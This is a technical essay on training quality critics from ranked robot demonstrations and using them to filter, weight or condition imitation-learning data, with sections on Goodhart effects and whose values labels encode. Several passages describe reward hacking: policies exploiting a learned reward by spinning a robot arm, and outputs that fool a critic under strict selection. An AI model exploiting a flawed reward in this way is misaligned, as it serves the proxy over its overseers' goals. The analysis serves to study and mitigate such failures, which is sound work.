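### The same features mark quality in new people and situations

A critic can also rely on a feature that correlates with quality in the ranked set but not elsewhere. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the game CoinRun to illustrate the general problem. The coin is always on the right, so agents trained on the game can confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

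Tien and colleagues studied how this happens when a program learns a reward from comparisons. They produced runs of varying quality by making an expert policy act randomly between 0% and 100% of the time, in steps of 20 points. They used the true reward to decide every comparison. The largest training set contained all 52,326 pairs from 324 runs, and the test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs.

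Their learned rewards ordered new pairs very accurately but led to poor policies, as described in the section on T-REX. In all three tasks, the learned reward also ranked that poor policy above one trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the learned reward ordered about 97% of ordinary test pairs correctly, but it gave the poor policy an average return of 45.0 and the good one 3.4. Their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6.

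The poor policy folds the robot's arm and spins it very fast. In the training data, fast movement correlated slightly with high reward, and the critic gave it a small positive weight. That weight hardly affected the order of ordinary runs, but at much higher speeds its effect outweighed everything else.

More labels helped in one task and barely helped in the other:

| Comparisons | Feeding: test accuracy | Feeding: policy success | Reaching: test accuracy | Reaching: policy success |
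|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 4.0% |
| 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 96.2% | 5.3% |
| 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 96.6% | 10.0% |

For reaching, removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds greatly improved the policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the critic misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Errors in the labels made the policies worse, and the harm was hard to detect from validation accuracy. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

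Leaving out relevant inputs was also harmful. Without the food's location, the learned reward produced a policy that brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the location was included. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so the robot didn't need the location to do the task, but the critic needed it to infer what the labels were based on. A critic for the Square task that receives only positions would have the same difficulty if the ranker cares about how hard the nut presses on the peg.

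People who record demonstrations don't usually search for behaviour that the critic overrates, whereas reinforcement learning does. They might start if a company paid them according to the critic's scores.

### What could unlimited comparisons determine?

Even if all five assumptions hold, comparisons leave some questions open. Skalse and colleagues identify which ones remain when comparisons are unlimited and preferences follow returns.

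If the ranker compares only whole attempts, the comparisons can't determine which part of an attempt deserves the credit. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, one can replace the reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Most of the added terms cancel when they are summed over an attempt. If Φ has the same value in every starting state and is zero once the task has ended, the change shifts every attempt's total by the same amount. For example, if Φ is 5 while the gripper holds the nut and 0 otherwise, then without discounting the change adds 5 to the step in which the arm grips the nut and subtracts 5 from the step in which it lets go. Every successful attempt has as many grips as releases, so its total stays the same. But segments in which the arm grips the nut now look better, and segments in which it places the nut look worse.

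If the ranker judges the segments themselves, the network can no longer distribute credit arbitrarily within a recording. L2D and T-REX instead label segments according to the ranking of whole recordings, and comparing many such segments does not make up for the missing judgements. High and low scores within a recording may therefore reflect how the network happened to distribute the credit, which is a reason for caution about using segment scores to cut out poor stretches.

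Answers from a ranker who never makes a mistake also don't show how much better one recording is than another, because they are the same whether the gap is large or small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a ranker makes fewer mistakes when the gap is larger, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the error rate. Noisy answers can therefore contain more information than perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that this requires unlimited data and errors that follow the model exactly.

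A ranking is enough for filtering recordings but not for comparing operators. Suppose one operator's attempts are all okay, while half of another's are excellent and half are poor. We can't tell whose average is higher if we know only that excellent is better than okay and okay is better than poor. Knox and colleagues use a similar example about a robot choosing between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The three outcomes rank the same whether the win is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win is 11.

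Moving a critic to a new robot or workplace can also make its ranking unreliable. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from demonstrations can be wrong by any amount wherever the new environment responds differently to the same action. Their result assumes that the reward depends on the state an action leads to as well as on the action. Comparisons of segments narrow the range of possible rewards, but they can't determine the reward for events that were impossible in the old environment. For example, if the nut could never slip out of the old gripper, no comparison shows how bad slipping is.

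### How few labels are enough?

In small artificial problems, ten ranked demonstrations can be plenty. Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on 100 random grid worlds of 6 by 6 cells. They generated demonstrations by moving at random, ranked them by true return, and measured the policy loss, which is how far the resulting policy's return falls short of the optimum:

| Ranked demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
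|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average policy loss | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Bayesian IRL ignores the ranking and treats the same demonstrations as attempts to act well. Its loss was around 3 no matter how many demonstrations it received.

The task is easy because the true reward is a weighted sum of four features that the learner already knows. The overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, so the learner has to find only three quantities. Two ranked demonstrations give one constraint on them, five give four, and ten give nine. It also helps that random movement tends to vary the features separately and that the ranking contains no errors.

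A critic of robot recordings must first learn which features matter. In the Atari experiments, Bayesian REX summarised the screen with 64 learned features, and a ranking of 12 runs gives at most 11 independent constraints on their weights. The ranking also helped the network learn the features. When the network learned them only from tasks that need no ranking, such as predicting the next screen or the player's action, the resulting policy scored 180 in Beam Rider and 0 in Enduro. When it learned them from the ranking alone, the policy scored 3,817 and 473.

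The grid-world figures therefore suggest how many labels it takes to weight a few known features, such as duration, knocks and jerk, but they are little guide to how many a network needs if it has to discover those features from images.

### Choosing what to label next

The reward functions sampled by Bayesian REX can also show where another label would help most. Suppose 100 of them fit the existing ranking. If 98 put recording C above recording D, asking the ranker about that pair will probably change little. If only 52 put E above F, either answer would be evidence against about half of them. An ensemble of networks trained on the same labels from different random starting points can be used in the same way.

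An even split is useful only if each function gives the two recordings clearly different scores. If every function gives E and F nearly the same score, the recordings may be equally good, and the ranker's answer would be close to random. It is better to ask the ranker about a pair where half of the functions score E much higher and the other half score F much higher.

The Breakout results show why disagreement should lead to labelling a demonstration rather than automatically rejecting it. A filter that used the 5th percentile would have discarded the policy that scored 401. Brown and colleagues instead added one run of that policy to the ranked set as the best and one run of the idle policy as the worst. These two labels raised the 5th percentile for the high-scoring policy from −370.2 to 289.1 and lowered the mean for the idle policy from 41.2 to −5.0.

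This approach can't find an error that all the functions share. In Seaquest, a player that does nothing scores no points, but the mean and 5th percentile of its predicted returns were both high. The researchers corrected this by adding a ranked run in which the player does nothing, but they already knew about the failure. Someone with thousands of unlabelled recordings should therefore also label a few at random, including some on which the functions agree.

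### How to test a critic

A good test has to rule out explanations other than quality. Duration is the most obvious one, and a score can depend on it without anyone having intended this. Xu and colleagues examined a published score that adds up the power of the arm's position signal over all frequencies, with lower values counting as better. They show that the score equals

T² × the average squared distance of the arm from the origin,

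where T is the number of time steps. Putting the same positions in a different order doesn't change the score, so it can't distinguish a smooth movement from a jerky one. The average squared distance also varies little between recordings of the same task. On the Square recordings, the score's ranking therefore has a correlation of 0.999 with duration, and it selects exactly the same 150 recordings as choosing the shortest half.

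A test can control for duration by using pairs of recordings of nearly equal length, one good and one poor. Choosing the shorter one would then be right about half the time, so a critic that does much better must be using something other than length. Xu and colleagues also call for comparisons that match the operators' skill, to separate the effect of who made the recordings from other differences.

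The test recordings should come from people who are absent from the ranked set, and from more people than in the Square data. A meaningless score would put three new operators, one per tier, in the right order one time in six, but would perfectly separate five good operators from five poor ones only one time in 252. Pairs of good and poor attempts by the same person, like those in robomimic's Can dataset, are also useful, but each recording then needs its own label. If a second person ranks some of the same pairs, the agreement between the two rankings shows how accurate the critic can reasonably be expected to be.

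The Bayesian REX paper contains a small test along these lines. After training on ranked runs by a program, Brown and colleagues had the critic score four human recordings of Beam Rider, each 1,000 steps long:

| Behaviour | Predicted return | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 12.4 | 1,092 |
| Tries to play but does badly | 10.7 | 396 |
| Moves and shoots but tries not to hit enemies | 8.4 | 176 |
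| Doesn't shoot and seeks out enemy bullets | 6.6 | 0 |

The order is correct, and duration can't explain it. The recording of the player who only pretends to play is especially useful, because a critic that rewards looking busy would overrate it. In Enduro, the critic also rated the best of the four recordings highest and the two that earned no points lowest. But there are only four staged recordings per game, and they differ much more than the better and okay operators do in the Square data.

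The number of labelled recordings should vary as well. One could train critics on 5, 10, 20, 50 and 150 of them, drawing several ranked sets of each size because a small set may contain only typical attempts. Varying the number of people separately from the number of recordings per person would show which is worth increasing. At each size, the critic should be compared with duration alone and with a weighted sum of a few simple measurements, because a network that needs 150 labels to match them is not worth training.

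Finally, the test should include several critics trained on the same labels from different random starting points, because rankings can be unstable. Xu and colleagues tested CUPID, a method that scores recordings by their estimated influence on a policy's success. They used it to rank the Square recordings three times, each time with a newly trained policy and new trial runs, and the correlations between the three rankings were only 0.16 to 0.31.

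## Does training on the selected demonstrations give better policies?

Even a critic that passes all of these tests may be of little use for choosing training data. Three claims about filtering are easy to confuse:

- The critic finds the good demonstrations.
- A policy trained on the critic's selection does better than one trained on equally many random demonstrations.
- That policy also does better than one trained on all the demonstrations.

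Filtering a dataset is worthwhile only if it produces a better policy than training on all the data, or if training on all the data takes too much compute. Kuhar and colleagues showed that L2D finds good recordings and probably beats random selection, but they did not train a policy on the full dataset.

### A controlled comparison

Xu and colleagues designed CuraEval to test these claims separately. For each of three robomimic tasks, they scored 300 recordings in several ways and kept the 75, 150 or 225 that scored highest. They compared the resulting policies with policies trained on random subsets of the same size and on all 300 recordings. Most of the policies use Diffusion Policy, a cloning method that gradually turns random noise into an action and can learn several ways of doing a task. The main experiments include 267 training runs, with three or six per condition.

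None of the selectors is a critic trained on rankings. They use duration, smoothness, the diversity of the arm's paths, or CUPID's influence estimates. CuraEval is therefore only indirect evidence about critics like L2D. The table shows average success rates on Square, in percent:

| Recordings kept | 75 | 150 | 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 62.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 |
| Shortest | 63.0 | 76.5 | 80.4 |
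| Least jerk | not tested | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Lowest spectral power of velocity | not tested | 72.8 | 82.4 |
| CUPID | 62.8 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Most diverse paths | 41.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

Training on the shortest or least jerky 150 of the 300 recordings raised the success rate by six to seven percentage points over training on a random 150. Both gains remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Policies trained on all 300 recordings succeeded in 79.7% of trials, and no selection significantly beat them on any task. The best selection in the table led the full dataset by 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 6.4, so a useful gain is still possible.

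The results for 75 recordings show that the first claim can be weak evidence for the others. Sixty of the shortest 75 recordings come from better operators, yet the shortest 75 were no more useful for training than a random 75. This may be partly because they contain less data, averaging 159 steps compared with 269 for the full set.

Two of the diversity selectors each kept 16 recordings from better operators, 24 from okay ones and 35 from worse ones, but the resulting policies succeeded in 47.0% and 58.0% of trials. Something other than the operators' skill must explain that difference, such as which situations the recordings cover.

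### How the test can create the gain

Xu and colleagues at first found a large benefit from filtering. They tested each policy at several stages of training, with 50 trials per stage, and reported the best result. Training on the shortest 225 recordings gave a success rate of 86.7%, compared with 76.7% for all 300. They then re-evaluated the same training runs using only the final stage, 200 trials and a common random seed. The success rates were now 79.5% for the shortest 225 and 80.5% for the full set. With a recurrent cloning method, the effect of filtering also changed, from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of one point.

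Reporting the best of several noisy tests inflates the result. If a policy's true success rate were 75% at each of 20 stages, and each stage were tested independently with 50 trials, the best result would average about 86%. The inflation also varies between runs, so two equally good datasets can appear to differ. Inflation can't be the whole explanation here, because the Diffusion Policy trained on all the data scored higher in the second evaluation than in the first. Xu and colleagues changed three things at once and did not measure their separate effects.

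Other results in this field may have the same problem. Mandlekar and colleagues report the best stage of each run. Kuhar and colleagues tested their simulated policies every 50 epochs for 2,000 epochs, and don't say whether their success rates are the best of these 40 tests.

### A smoothness score that measures duration

The spectral score that ranks the Square recordings almost exactly by duration comes from *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, which presents it as a measure of smoothness. A short derivation shows where the duration comes in. The score splits the arm's position x(t) into frequencies,

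X(k) = Σ x(t) exp(−2πikt/T), summed over the T time steps,

and adds up the power |X(k)|² at all T frequencies. Multiplying out |X(k)|² gives one term for every pair of time steps. When these are added over all frequencies, the terms that pair two different time steps cancel, and each term that pairs a time step with itself counts T times. The score is therefore

Σ |X(k)|² = T Σ ‖x(t)‖² = T² × the average of ‖x(t)‖².

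A jerky movement has more of its power at high frequencies, but the sum weights every frequency equally and so loses this information. Since the average of ‖x(t)‖² varies little within a task, T² largely determines the ranking.

Filtering by the score can still beat training on everything, and the study that introduced it has some of the strongest evidence for filtering. In one dataset, 15 non-experts recorded attempts at the Square and Can tasks. Training on only the best-scoring half raised the success rate from 44% to 79% on Square and from 31% to 86% on Can. In another test, five older adults steered a real robot arm to open a microwave. Keeping 60% of each person's recordings raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%.

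The study did not train policies on random subsets, but a lucky choice of which recordings to drop is unlikely to explain such large gains, since random subsets on Square did worse than the full set in CuraEval. Choosing the shortest recordings might have worked just as well as the spectral score. On the robomimic Square data, the gain was only from 87% to 90%, about as much as results vary between training runs. Filtering may therefore help much more when many recordings contain long stretches of trial and error.

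On the non-experts' Can recordings, a policy trained on demonstrations filtered by the human quality labels reached only 71%, 15 points less than one trained on demonstrations selected by the spectral score. So even a critic that reproduced those labels perfectly would not have chosen the best training set.

### Predictable actions as a sign of quality

DemInf, the method that Hejna and colleagues propose, needs no labels and measures how well the state predicts the operator's action. It uses the mutual information between states S and actions A,

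I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S).

The entropy H(A) is high if the dataset contains many different actions, and H(A | S) is low if the state largely determines the operator's action. Mutual information is therefore highest when operators take many different actions but respond consistently to each state.

To score individual recordings, DemInf first compresses states and short sequences of actions into a few numbers each. For every recorded step, it finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where two steps are close only if both their states and their actions are close. It then counts how many states lie within that distance of the step's state, and does the same for the actions. The step contributes more to the mutual information when these counts are low. A recording's score is the average contribution of its steps.

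Filtering with DemInf beat training on the full dataset by over 10% on Can when the policies learned from camera images. It was also the only method tested that beat full-dataset training on Square. In a real task, putting a pen in a cup, training on the half of the demonstrations that DemInf selected worked much better than training on a random half, but training on all of them worked slightly better still. The researchers suggest that this harder task needed more data, even if some of it was poor. Each policy had only 15 trials, so the small difference could be due to chance.

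A known weakness of DemInf is that it can score pauses too highly. An arm that stays still is very predictable, so a recording in which the operator hovers above the peg may score higher. Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses first and checking that every recording completes the task. A critic trained on rankings could learn to penalize hovering if the ranked recordings contain different amounts of it.

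Selecting for predictability can also favour a fragile strategy. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) had a robot tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle by either sliding the bin or picking it up and placing it. Two thirds of the recordings used sliding. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. DemInf gave the pick-and-place recordings lower scores because they varied more, and the policies trained on its selection kept sliding the bin. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding recordings, and policies trained on its selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time.

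On the robomimic tasks, DemInf's filtered datasets had the highest average quality by the human labels, but policies trained on CUPID's filtered datasets performed as well or better. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* reports that DemInf did better on Square, with a success rate of 89% compared with 77% for CUPID. The two studies used different amounts of data and different evaluations, so their disagreement is another reason not to rely on a single comparison.

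### Planting known defects

Human recordings differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a selection works. In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) avoided this problem by adding defects to clean simulated recordings. The robot had to carry an object to a goal, and 40% of the recordings were defective. Some had subtle defects, such as a tremor or shaky movements. Others had what Bedi calls a structural defect, in which the gripper opens too early and drops the object.

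With subtle defects, the policy trained on all recordings succeeded in 55% of trials, and the one trained on clean recordings succeeded in 72%. Training on recordings selected by a standard method for detecting unusual ones closed almost the entire gap, although results varied widely between training runs. The same method could not detect the early release, and a smoothness score ranked most of the defective recordings above clean ones. The most successful score compared each recording's whole trajectory, including the states, with its nearest neighbours. It ranked 86% of pairs correctly, but training on the recordings it selected closed less than half of the gap between 36% success with all recordings and 63% with clean ones.

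In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), Bedi repeated the early-release test in a more realistic simulator, with 16 clean and 64 defective recordings. For each score, Bedi kept the 60 highest-ranked recordings. AUROC is again the share of pairs that the score orders correctly, where each pair here is one clean and one defective recording.

| Score | AUROC | Policy success |
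|---|---|---|
| When the gripper opens | 0.804 | 13% |
| Gripper timing and smoothness combined | 0.761 | 91% |
| Closeness to neighbouring clean recordings | 0.712 | 59% |
| Closeness to the average clean recording | 0.638 | 90% |

Training on all 80 recordings gave a success rate of 3%, and training on only the 16 clean ones gave 93%. The selection method that detected defects best led to one of the worst policies. Bedi concludes that researchers should judge a selection method by the policy it produces instead of by the defects it detects.

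However, the design exaggerates the contrast. Only 16 recordings were clean, so even a perfect ranking would have kept 44 defective ones, reducing their share from 80% to 73%. The policy's success then depends heavily on which defective recordings remain, which AUROC doesn't measure. Accurate detection would have helped much more if only the top 16 recordings had been kept, so how useful a critic is can depend greatly on how many recordings its user keeps.

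Duration again confounded the comparison. The defective recordings ran for 500 steps and the clean ones for about 325, so five of the scores initially separated them perfectly. After Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the AUROC of those five fell to between 0.44 and 0.76.

### Why worse recordings can help

Filtering raises the average quality of the data but reduces the amount. Mandlekar and colleagues' results for recurrent cloning on Square help to separate the two effects:

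| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| 100 recordings by better operators | 66.0% |
| The same, plus 100 by worse operators | 73.3% |
| The same, plus 100 by okay operators | 74.0% |
| 200 by one experienced operator | 84.0% |

An extra 100 recordings helped about equally whether they came from the "okay" operators or the "worse" ones. Quality still matters when the number of recordings is the same, since 200 by the experienced operator were more useful than 200 of mixed quality. But a filter only removes recordings and doesn't add better ones in their place.

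Worse recordings can also cover situations that good recordings lack. A cloned policy makes small errors that take it into states a skilled operator rarely visits. For example, it might lower the nut slightly to the left of the peg. If every training recording shows a clean placement, none shows how to recover from this error, but a recording of a worse operator who missed the peg and tried again does. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* acknowledges this benefit too, even though its purpose is to filter out poor recordings.

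The same recording also contains the miss, which the policy may copy. How much harm this does depends partly on the learner. When Mandlekar and colleagues added the worse operators' recordings on Square, plain cloning did worse but a recurrent policy did better. This is possibly because a recurrent policy can use the preceding steps to tell whether it is in the middle of a smooth approach or a correction.

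The kind of mistake also matters. Bedi points out that random wobbles tend to average out as recordings accumulate, but a wrong action repeated at the same point does not. Shaky operators may therefore do little harm in a large dataset, while several operators who share a bad habit could do a lot.

The benefit of selection also depends on the task. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any recording made policies worse on Square, while about 15% of the data was enough for the simpler Lift task. On Transport, where one arm must pass a hammer to the other, some recordings made policies worse, and a policy trained on less than a third of the data outperformed a published one. *Learning from the Best* (2026) also reports a 16% higher success rate on Transport after training on just 50 of the 300 recordings, selected for smoothness.

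### Weighting steps instead of dropping recordings

If a recording contains both a mistake and a useful correction, it makes sense to score its parts separately. *SARM* (2025) does this with a model that estimates how far the task has progressed at each moment. For each short stretch, it calculates the gain in progress r and converts it to a weight,

w = (r − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ, limited to the range from 0 to 1,

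where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains. A stretch with average progress has a weight of 0.5, and one that falls two standard deviations below average has no weight. When an operator misses the peg, estimated progress stalls or falls, so the miss counts for little in the cloning loss. Progress rises again during the correction, which keeps a high weight.

*Grana* (2026) tested a similar weighting on two assembly tasks, a model aeroplane and a model car. The robot learned from 20 demonstrations and 12 of its own successful attempts. Weighted cloning succeeded in 75% and 67% of trials on the two tasks, compared with 50% and 42% for unweighted cloning on the same data. Each policy had 12 trials per task, so weighted cloning succeeded 17 times out of 24 and unweighted cloning 11 times. If weighting made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about one time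 in seven. *TOPReward* (2026) adds some support, since weighting by progress beat unweighted cloning on all six of its real robot tasks, each with 50 demonstrations of uneven quality.

Both experiments compare weighting with ordinary training on all the data, the comparison that matters most to someone who already has the recordings. But progress is a narrower standard than the one a ranker would use. These weights would penalise hovering but give full credit to an operator who quickly forces the nut onto the peg.

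A stricter alternative is to remove poor stretches. *RynnValue* (2026) describes a filter that drops every frame not followed by net progress. Such a filter may remove an essential part of the task because that part scores lower than others. Hejna and colleagues decided against filtering single steps for this reason. On Square, their score was lowest while the arm was grasping the nut, so a step-by-step filter could have deleted many of the grasps. *ARS* (2026) avoids this by dividing the task into stages according to progress and keeping the best fraction of stretches within each stage.

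Judging a recording by the average score of its parts can give worse results. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, divided recordings with the early-release defect into four phases, scored each phase with the measure that seemed to work best for it, and averaged the four rankings. Of the three strategies compared, this was the worst in two of three tasks and the best in none. Only the lifting phase contained the defect, so the other three rankings added noise and reduced the informative one to a quarter of the weight. Success varied widely between training runs, in one case from 0% to 100%, and the filter again kept 60 of 80 recordings although only 16 were clean. The dilution doesn't depend on those details, however. L2D's percentage of good segments has the same weakness when one mistake ruins an attempt, and ranking recordings by their lowest segment score might then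 work better.

Dropping whole recordings makes most sense when little in them is worth copying. Robometer, for example, selected from recordings of many activities, and most of that data was irrelevant to the task. Weighting is more promising when data is scarce and the faults are brief, as long as the critic can locate the faults. L2D's segment scores may not be reliable enough for this.

A third option, conditioning, keeps all the data and gives the policy a quality label for each example. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026), which studies robot policies that take images and written instructions as input, does this by adding a quality tag to each instruction. The policy can then learn from poor examples without treating them as equal to good ones, and a user can request high quality when running it. The study uses the same quality scores for weighting, filtering and conditioning,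 so differences between the scores don't affect its comparison of the three methods. The same comparison would suit L2D's scores, which Kuhar and colleagues used only for filtering.

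## Is a quality critic a model of human values?

Filtering, weighting and conditioning all push a policy towards behaviour that the critic scores highly. Whether people should want this depends on what the scores measure. In most of the experiments so far, they measure how well somebody carried out a task the researchers had chosen. Every operator in the Square recordings was trying to put the nut on the peg, and the labels compare their skill at it. A critic trained on those labels can learn what competent work on that task looks like, but it can't learn whether the goal was worth pursuing, because every demonstration had the same goal.

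### Skill at a task and the worth of the task

Suppose Ana and Ben each steer a robot to clear a dinner table. Ana puts the leftovers in the fridge, while Ben scrapes them into the bin. Both work quickly and smoothly and break nothing. A critic trained on recordings labelled for skill would probably score both attempts highly, and both scores would be correct as judgements of skill. But a household that wants to keep its leftovers would prefer Ana's attempt to Ben's, even if Ana's were clumsy.

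In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, Ana and Ben have equally good planners and different reward functions. Labels for execution mostly compare planners with the same goal. Similarly, in Robomimic's Can dataset, the operator who tosses the can away may do so skilfully, and the toss counts as a failure only because the task is to put the can in the other bin. Robometer can account for a change of task because its input includes a written instruction, but someone still has to choose the instruction, and the score doesn't depend on whether it was a good one.

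The line between skill and aims is not sharp. Deciding how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a knock is a small value judgement, and a ranking of Square recordings can reflect it. A ranker could also compare aims directly by placing Ana's recording above Ben's. The Bradley–Terry model would treat that comparison like any other, so these critics are narrow because of what people have chosen to rank.

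Comparisons can even express aims that people can't state or perform. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites the view that human feedback is particularly useful for intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. A patient who can't describe how a feeding robot should approach, or steer one, may still know at once which of two approaches feels more respectful. A critic trained on the patient's answers would capture something the patient values that no written goal contains.

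This is a good reply, but it covers only aims that make a visible difference between the recordings. The robot can learn little from the patient's answers about what to do when someone refuses food, unless some recordings show a refusal. Ambitious value learning would need correct scores for that case and for many others that nobody has thought to record.

### Whose standard is it?

If operators rank their own attempts, the critic learns the operators' standard. In the Square data, the researchers sorted the operators into classes, so the critic learns the researchers' standard. If a company pays people to rank warehouse recordings by its guidelines, the critic learns what the company wants, which may include a pace that the people working beside the robot dislike.

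Coyne distinguishes three roles for the people who label the outputs of language models, and the distinction applies equally well to recordings:

- Under *extension*, labellers answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule them.
- Under *evidence*, labellers provide information about something independent of the designers, such as whether a statement is true or what a community finds offensive.
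- Under *authority*, labellers decide the matter. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group, and probably also the organisation's consent to be bound by it.

How to handle disagreement between labellers depends on their role. If they serve as an extension of the designers, they should all be applying one standard, so disagreement is noise. If their labels are evidence of what a community thinks, a 60–40 split is part of what the designers want to know. If the labellers have authority over the outcome, the designers need a fair way to settle a split. Agreement between labellers is therefore a sensible check on labels about facts or the designers' wishes, but the wrong check when the labellers represent people who differ.

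Coyne recommends separating the questions and choosing a role for each. For a factory robot, an engineer's labels could be evidence about which grips damage the nut. The owner's guidelines could settle how much damage is acceptable, and a representative group of workers could decide how close the arm may swing to people.

### How averaging produces an order nobody holds

Most critics learn from pooled answers, without knowing who gave which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what the Bradley–Terry model does with such data. Given unlimited comparisons between random pairs, it orders the options by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting:

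BC(a) = average, over all options b, of the probability that a ranker prefers a to b.

Suppose half of the rankers care most about speed and half about gentle handling. The table shows how many of the other three recordings each one beats:

| Recording | Rankers who value speed | Rankers who value gentleness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and rough | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fairly fast, fairly gentle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
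| Fairly slow, fairly rough | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow and gentle | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The critic puts the fairly fast, fairly gentle recording first, although no ranker does. This is a reasonable compromise, but the outcome is harder to defend in a synthetic test by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Each option in the test has a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option is worth its number to everyone. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth twice its number to half of the rankers and nothing to the rest, so these options still have the highest average worth. Half of the rankers put them at the top and half at the bottom. The critic puts them near the middle, level with undisputed options worth only about 0.35 to 0.45.

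This happens because a comparison doesn't record how much the ranker cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when rankers differ in ways the data don't show, no method can always rank options correctly by their average worth from comparisons alone. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

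Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested critics on real comparisons of chatbot replies, where raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Each test pair contained a safe reply and a harmful reply to a prompt designed to trick the chatbot. A critic trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, and one trained on both sets did so in 25.1%. They then trained a critic to predict a distribution of scores for each reply. Judging replies by the low end of that distribution reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide distribution can reveal that standards conflict, but using the low end favours caution, and the comparisons can't show whether that is the right choice.

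### Why filtering limits the damage

How much harm a partial or mistaken standard does depends on how hard a system pushes towards it. Suppose a filter keeps the top fraction q of a pool. Let p(τ) be the share of the pool made up by recording τ. After filtering, the share of each kept recording is p(τ)/q, and the share of every other recording is zero. For any kind of behaviour B, then,

share of B after filtering = (share of the pool that shows B and passes the filter) / q ≤ (share of B before filtering) / q.

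If operators force the nut onto the peg in 1% of the recordings, keeping only the top-scoring third can raise their share to 3% at most, even if the critic gives those recordings the highest scores.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far filtering moves the data from the original pool. It is the average of log(new share / old share) over the filtered data. That ratio is 1/q for every kept recording, so the divergence is log(1/q), or about 1.1 for the top third. Choosing the best of N random candidates similarly makes any behaviour at most N times as common, and its divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). For N = 3, this bound is 0.43.

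Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this kind of selection, which she called quantilization, as a safer alternative to maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that picking at random from the top 10% of a distribution of actions has at most ten times the expected cost of picking from the whole distribution. A tenfold increase is tolerable only if the original distribution was fairly safe.

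The limit also applies only to the training data, and a cloned policy can drift into states that are missing from the data. It covers only one round of filtering. If a robot trains on the best third of its recordings, makes new attempts and filters those the same way, a behaviour can become up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as common after ten rounds.

A filter can be too strict as well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs. A good one and a mediocre one each make up 49% of the pool, and a trick that fools the critic makes up 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the critic scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. This critic looks accurate, since it correctly orders 92% of random pairs of different outputs. The same figures show what filtering with it would do:

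| Share of the pool kept | Share of tricks | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top half | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top third | 6% | 0.87 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate filtering helps a great deal, but keeping only the top 5% is worse than keeping everything. A system that maximised the critic's score would produce only the trick.

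Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when a critic's errors are independent of quality, the effect of stricter selection depends on how rare extreme errors are. If they are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, stricter selection keeps raising quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not very rare, the average quality of what passes eventually falls back to that of the whole pool. For example, if a tracking glitch gave huge scores to a random 1% of the recordings, the top 1% would consist entirely of the affected recordings, which would be no better on average than the rest.

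A theorem in Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) indicates how accurate the critic has to be. They state it for policies, but the same inequality holds for a filtered pool. Let r be the correlation between score and quality in the pool, and let m be the number of standard deviations by which the average kept score exceeds the pool's average. Then average quality rises by at least

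[m − √((1 − r²)(1/q − 1))] / r

standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, m is about 1.09 for the top third. The guaranteed change is then positive if r is above about 0.64. For the top 5%, r has to be above about 0.88. These are worst-case figures, and they concern the quality of the recordings, which doesn't always determine the quality of the policy.

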